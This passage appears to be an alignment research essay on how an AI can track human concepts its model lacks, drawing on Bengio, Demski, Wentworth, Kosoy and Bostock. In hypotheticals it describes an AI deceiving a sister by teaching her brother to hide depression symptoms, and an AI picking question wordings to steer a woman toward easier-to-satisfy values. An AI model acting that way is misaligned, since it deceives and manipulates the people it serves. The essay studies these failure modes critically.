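Yoshua Bengio wants an AI that predicts without having goals of its own. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he proposes training it on data that separates known facts from people's claims. A step he calls truthification puts each statement in one of two forms. A statement known to be true, such as a proven theorem, appears as a plain fact. Anything else, from a tweet to a claim in a scientific paper, appears as a record that someone wrote it. The AI learns to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. Users can later put a question in the factual form and get the AI's own estimate, whereas an ordinary model might predict what a person would say.

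For the 200 verdicts, this would mean training on "the evaluator called summary 17 honest" and never on "summary 17 is honest". Her four mistaken verdicts would then appear as true statements about her, and a model could predict them perfectly without lowering its estimate of how well it understands honesty. Fictional blueprints would likewise appear only as things people have written. If the statements presented as fact are all true, they belong in the top row of the table of mistakes, where predicting the labeller has no advantage.

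It brings no disadvantage either. Bengio does not claim to have solved the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed, since the AI might know that something is true and fail to report it. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, its confident answers will be reliable, so people can refuse any action it cannot confidently call safe. For uncertain matters such as future harm, they would ask whether the probability lies within a certain range, a question that has a definite answer.

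The guarantee is easiest to believe for theorems. Few statements about honesty or kindness are certain enough to go into the factual form, so the AI would have to work out what "summary 17 is honest" means from how people use "honest" in other sentences, most of which record what somebody wrote. Bengio named this problem when a listener asked which part of the plan might be hardest. He has arguments that the meanings of such statements should not drift during training, but he could not completely rule out drift. He suggested testing for it by comparing those meanings with an ordinary language model's, but this test would miss any error the ordinary model shares.

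## What to do when the AI has no matching variable

No training method can tie an AI's behaviour to a variable it doesn't have. Premise 4 is that language can solve this problem, because a person and an AI can talk until one adopts the other's concept or they agree on a new one. Demski gave two cases that test this premise, one about depression and one about ancestors' ghosts.

### One illness or several linked problems

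People usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes bad sleep, tiredness, low mood and so on. But Demski notes in *The Pointers Problem* that many psychologists think it is a set of problems that keep each other going. Linking five such problems directly takes ten connections, one for each pair, while a hidden condition needs only five, one to each problem. A mind with limited memory therefore has good reason to invent the hidden condition whether or not it exists. Anyone who believes in the condition believes in an extra fact, since in principle a man could be depressed and have none of the five problems. His sister may then want the depression itself gone, as well as wanting him to sleep.

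Demski imagines people who can't keep all the links in mind, and an AI that knows every link but has no variable for depression. What should the AI do for the sister?

It could try to convince her that her brother is cured. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that he is depressed, and expects to see each of five problems with probability 0.8 if he is depressed and 0.2 if he isn't. Each problem she doesn't see cuts the odds of depression by a factor of four. If she sees none of the five, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, and she is 99.9% sure that he is well. Teaching him to hide his symptoms would produce that belief, just as action B produced a smile.

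The AI would also fail if it planned with her model instead. Suppose it can restore the brother's sleep, and the other four problems would then fade. In her model, bad sleep is an effect of depression, and changing an effect doesn't change its cause, so the AI would predict better sleep but no change in the depression. It would reject the treatment that works and look for one that acts on a hidden cause that doesn't exist.

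### A morality that rests on ghosts

In Demski's harder version of the ghost example, a woman bases her whole morality on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned there are no ghosts, she might keep the values and drop the explanation. She might instead discard everything she had justified by the ghosts, which would leave her with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, and little interest in truth or family. Or she might try to work out which values she would have had anyway and which the belief had warped. Demski says she needs "philosophical help" to choose.

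If someone wants ghosts to be happy, convincing her that they are would be deceptive. Another suggestion, from the discussion of Wentworth's post, was for the AI to do whatever would make the ghosts happy if they were real. That would do little harm if they wanted incense, but a great deal if they wanted revenge on the next village.

One commenter thought the case contrived, because a person who stopped believing in ghosts would keep most of her motives and go on protecting her family. This is probably true of most people, since those who lose a religious faith rarely become murderers. But Demski's worry extends beyond religion. Hardly anything people value appears in a fundamental description of the world, so an AI might predict the world well using very different concepts. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued that conscious experience, as people conceive of it, corresponds to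 nothing real. If he is right, suffering may be no more real than the ghosts. The reply in the discussion was that tables and happiness don't have to be fundamental for someone to want more of them. That seems correct, but it assumes that the AI can find something in its own model that counts as a table or as happiness.

### Translation that can report an error

Wentworth proposes translating variables between models with a general method that reports an error when it finds no match. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early form of this idea, in which the designer describes the objects that matter and the agent searches its learned model for structures that fit the description. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. Failing is safer, since a long enough search will probably turn up something that fits by accident.

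De Blanc's method returns the best map it can find, however poor, without warning that the map is poor. His corridor results suggest that one could add a check by translating a state into the other ontology and back, then seeing whether it returns to where it started. The two ends of the corridor always did, the old inner places did about 85% of the time, and the new middle place did only 28% of the time. If nothing in the AI's model distinguishes "the ancestors are content" from "the ancestors are angry", both translate into the same state. The translation back can't be right for both, so their average return rate is at most 50%. An AI could treat a low rate as an error, although somebody would have to choose the threshold.

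*Condensation*, Demski's 2025 account of a theory by Sam Eisenstat, gives some grounds for expecting few errors. It describes an information desk where visitors ask several questions at once and clerks answer from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Anything that two answers have in common should go in its own notebook, because otherwise a clerk who got both questions would fetch the same text twice. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same data will contain nearly equivalent variables, so their users can translate between them.

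If the theory applies to depression, the AI might acquire the missing concept by reorganising what it already knows around the questions people ask about sleep, mood and appetite. Conversation is a good way to find out what those questions are. But the theorem covers only efficient concepts, and many human concepts may not be efficient. It also allows new variables that can't be defined in terms of the old ones, so the AI might have a better concept than "depression" and be unable to define it in words the sister knows.

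Wentworth accepts that there is no obviously right way to handle the errors. The AI learns from translation that the woman's ghosts are missing from its model, but her original question is still unanswered.

### Trusting the AI's estimate

Demski doubts that translation is the right aim even for depression. He argues that when the AI's model differs from the sister's, she should want reason to believe that its estimate of her brother's depression is robustly correlated with his actual depression. A correlation with her own estimate would not be enough, because the AI could produce it by fooling her.

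She can believe that someone else tracks depression better than she does. Demski's example is a psychiatrist who has also studied philosophy, holds a doctorate in research psychology, and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Suppose she thinks that she judges correctly 80% of the time and the psychiatrist 95%, with independent errors and even odds to begin with. When they disagree, the probability that the psychiatrist is right is

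(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

and she should defer. She doesn't need to understand the theory or translate it into hers.

Her confidence in the AI is itself an estimate, and an AI could deliberately increase it. Demski allows her to examine the AI's design as well as its answers, including for signs that it is trying to fool her, so the criterion is only as reliable as her examination. In the ghost example, there may be no truth to track, and Demski concedes that it is then up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model.

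Demski gives a related argument about beliefs. Suppose an AI has a woman's utility function exactly right but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese. She has no reason to trust its plans. If seeing how the AI learned its model would lead her to trust that model, then an AI that reasoned from her prior would come to trust the model too, so she loses nothing by having the AI start from her beliefs. Demski means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not their actual beliefs, which are often terrible. The endorsed beliefs include views about how to revise one's values when the world turns out to be different. The participant who wanted the AI to use human concepts, adjusted in ways people would endorse, proposed much the same thing. Both proposals assume that there is a fact about what the woman would endorse.

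### A picture loose enough to survive discoveries

Vanessa Kosoy, the reviewer who objected that people learn, suggested a way to make a utility function apply to every hypothesis a person might come to believe. Her proposal starts from a fixed model of what the person cares about. The model defines the possible states and how good each one is, but only loosely constrains how one state leads to another. Every hypothesis about the world must refine this model. A hypothesis can add any amount of detail, as long as it assigns each detailed state to one of the original states and stays within the loose constraints. A detailed state has the same utility as the original state it is assigned to.

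Suppose the loose model has two states, "depressed" (utility 0) and "well" (utility 1). Its rules are that a depressed person stays depressed the next month with probability at least 0.5, and that a well person becomes depressed with probability at most 0.2. The AI's hypothesis has no such states. It counts how many of two linked problems a patient has, with these probabilities for the following month:

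| Problems this month | None next month | One next month | Two next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If "depressed" means having at least one problem, the hypothesis obeys both rules. If it means having both problems, a patient with only one counts as healthy but becomes depressed with probability 0.4, which is over the limit. The AI therefore has to use the first definition, which describes depression in terms of the AI's own variables.

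Which meanings are allowed depends on how loose the rules are. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 would admit both meanings, but also an absurd one on which only people with no problems are depressed. Tighter rules, however, might exclude the true account of the illness. The full formalism also covers what people observe, which should help to exclude the absurd meaning. It won't always be enough to decide between two sensible ones, and Kosoy's list of unsolved questions includes hypotheses that nobody can tell apart by observation.

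Kosoy, like Demski, wants the AI to adopt the person's prior as well as her utility function. But if the person already acts almost optimally given her prior, an AI with the same prior shouldn't be able to do any better. Kosoy answers that the AI can observe and do different things than the person can. In particular, it has a computer it can program, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

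The ghost example fits less well. If the woman's loose model contains only contented and angry ancestors, even a hypothesis without ancestors has to map each of its states to one or the other. The AI might then count lit incense as contentment, and no error would appear. She could add a state for there being no ancestors, but she would have to say how good that state is, which she doesn't know.

| Answer | Depression | Ancestor ghosts | What it leaves open |
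|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with errors (Wentworth) | Matches it to a pattern of linked problems | Reports an error | What to do after an error |
| Tracking the truth (Demski) | Relies on the AI's estimate once the sister has reason to trust it | People decide what a better account would be | Whether the AI deserves the trust |
| Endorsed revision (Demski and a participant) | Adjusts the concept as she would endorse | Revises her values as she would endorse | What she would endorse |
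| Fixed loose model (Kosoy) | Finds a definition that obeys the rules | Forces an interpretation | Which of several permitted interpretations to use |

### What a conversation adds

Most of what the last column leaves open concerns the person, and her behaviour won't reveal it, but the AI could ask her. A doctor whose patient wants her depression gone may think of depression as a set of linked problems, but can still ask what she misses most. The doctor can explain that bad sleep and low mood make each other worse, and suggest counting the treatment as a success when she sleeps through the night and enjoys seeing her friends again. She may answer that this leaves out her sense that nothing matters, and the doctor can add it. They end up with a concept that neither had at the start, without having to translate exactly between their original ones.

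An AI could do the same for the woman with the ghosts, for example by asking whether she would keep a promise that no ancestor knew about. Such questions can reveal motives that she leaves out of her usual explanation. One of Demski's readers pointed out that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because she likes incense. This is an advantage of language over Kosoy's rules or a search for the best map, which have to work with whatever the person's model already contains.

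The AI also has to explain its own concepts, and there is some evidence about how well current models do this. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines need new words for concepts that only one side has. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word, on examples such as a request that used the word, paired with a one-sentence answer. Then they asked the model what the word meant, and tested its description by using it in the prompt in place of the word.

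Across seven concepts, the new words moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its normal answers to the training examples. The model's own descriptions of the words moved it 83% of the way. For one concept, answers that use "like" a lot, the word moved it 103% of the way and the description only 32%. But on the whole, the model could describe in English something it had learned only from examples. Since nothing else in the network changed, each word must have relied on abilities the network already had, as the own-variables objection would predict.

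The test shows that a description works on a model, not that a person would understand it. When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If an AI told the sister that her brother's illness was a kind of "lack", she would think she had understood, and another AI might confirm the explanation.

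### Answers that depend on the question

A patient usually knows whether she feels better, but the woman who no longer believes in her ancestors' ghosts may have no view about what follows from that. Asking her can then create a view rather than reveal one she already had. She might say yes if the AI asks whether she still wants to honour her ancestors, and no if it asks whether she wants to go on obeying people who don't exist, though neither wording is false.

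The AI may also have a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose it can satisfy 60% of her wishes if she keeps the values she justified by the ghosts and 95% if she drops them. Of people like her, 70% keep those values after the first wording and 30% after the second. An AI that aims to satisfy whatever she ends up wanting expects

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.705

from the first wording and

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845

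from the second, so it will choose the second. It gets a better score by leaving her with easier wishes, and it never has to lie to her.

Demski considers an AI that serves only the person as she is now, or was a moment ago. Such an AI gains nothing by changing her, but a moment ago she had no view on the matter, apart from wanting to think about it carefully. Another proposal, which Demski traces to Stuart Armstrong, is for the AI to ignore, when planning, any route by which it could manipulate her. Someone then has to say which routes count as manipulation, and telling her the truth about ghosts changes her values at least as much as flattery would. In the extreme case, where she accepts whatever the AI suggests, an AI that ignores its influence on her would serve a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it was to suggest each one.

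A more modest precaution would be to ask in several ways, with some time in between, and treat conflicting answers as another kind of error. This would help detect carelessly worded questions, but it would be less effective against a gradual change in a person's values over hundreds of conversations that all push the same way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes alignment as a two-way process and warns that people may drift from their own ideal values through interacting with AI.

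Some concepts may also be impossible to replace through conversation. *Possible Limits of Conceptual Engineering* (Eklund, 2023) mentions the possibility that some concepts are innate and so can't be revised, and that many others are very hard to revise. If the idea of a hidden self that suffers is one of these, the sister could sincerely agree to the doctor's definition and still care about something else, so the AI would have her consent to a concept she doesn't use.

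### Situations nobody has described

In all these cases, somebody can at least state the question. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that this will not hold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post responds to Anthropic's version of the persona account, which says that a model learns many characters from text and later training selects one of them. Bostock grants that this works at present, because human writing is full of helpful people and so a few examples are enough to select a helpful character.

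But it contains no real superintelligences. A model trained to superintelligence would need variables that appear in nobody's picture of the world, and Bostock makes up words for them. Today's virtuous assistant would have to extrapolate to form a view on "plorking humanity's greenge", as opposed to "warthing" it, and Bostock expects enormous amounts of training on programming and maths to shape that extrapolation. People who became wiser in a way they approved of would extrapolate by a different process, and there is no reason for the two processes to arrive at the same values. Bostock doesn't claim to know how human values form, only that they form differently.

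The first commenter replied that people have no kind superintelligent humans to imitate either. If they made themselves much smarter, they too would have to use some process that might change what they care about. The commenter thought selecting embryos seemed fairly safe but could raise intelligence only by a limited amount, while augmenting brains directly might go wrong in much the same way as training an AI.

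This is a fair reply to the complaint about missing examples, since any mind that outgrows its ancestors will lack them. It doesn't address the possibility that people and models extrapolate differently, which also limits what a conversation can do. The AI could explain what greenge is, and people might form a view about it, as they did about genetic engineering once they had the idea. But they would need time, and an AI acting on thousands of such matters might not wait. Another commenter proposed staying within reach of human descriptions for as long as possible, by building AI safety researchers of roughly human ability and leaving the development of superintelligence to them. Such characters appear in the training text, so words should select them about as well as they select a helpful assistant, but the researchers would still have to work out how to handle greenge.
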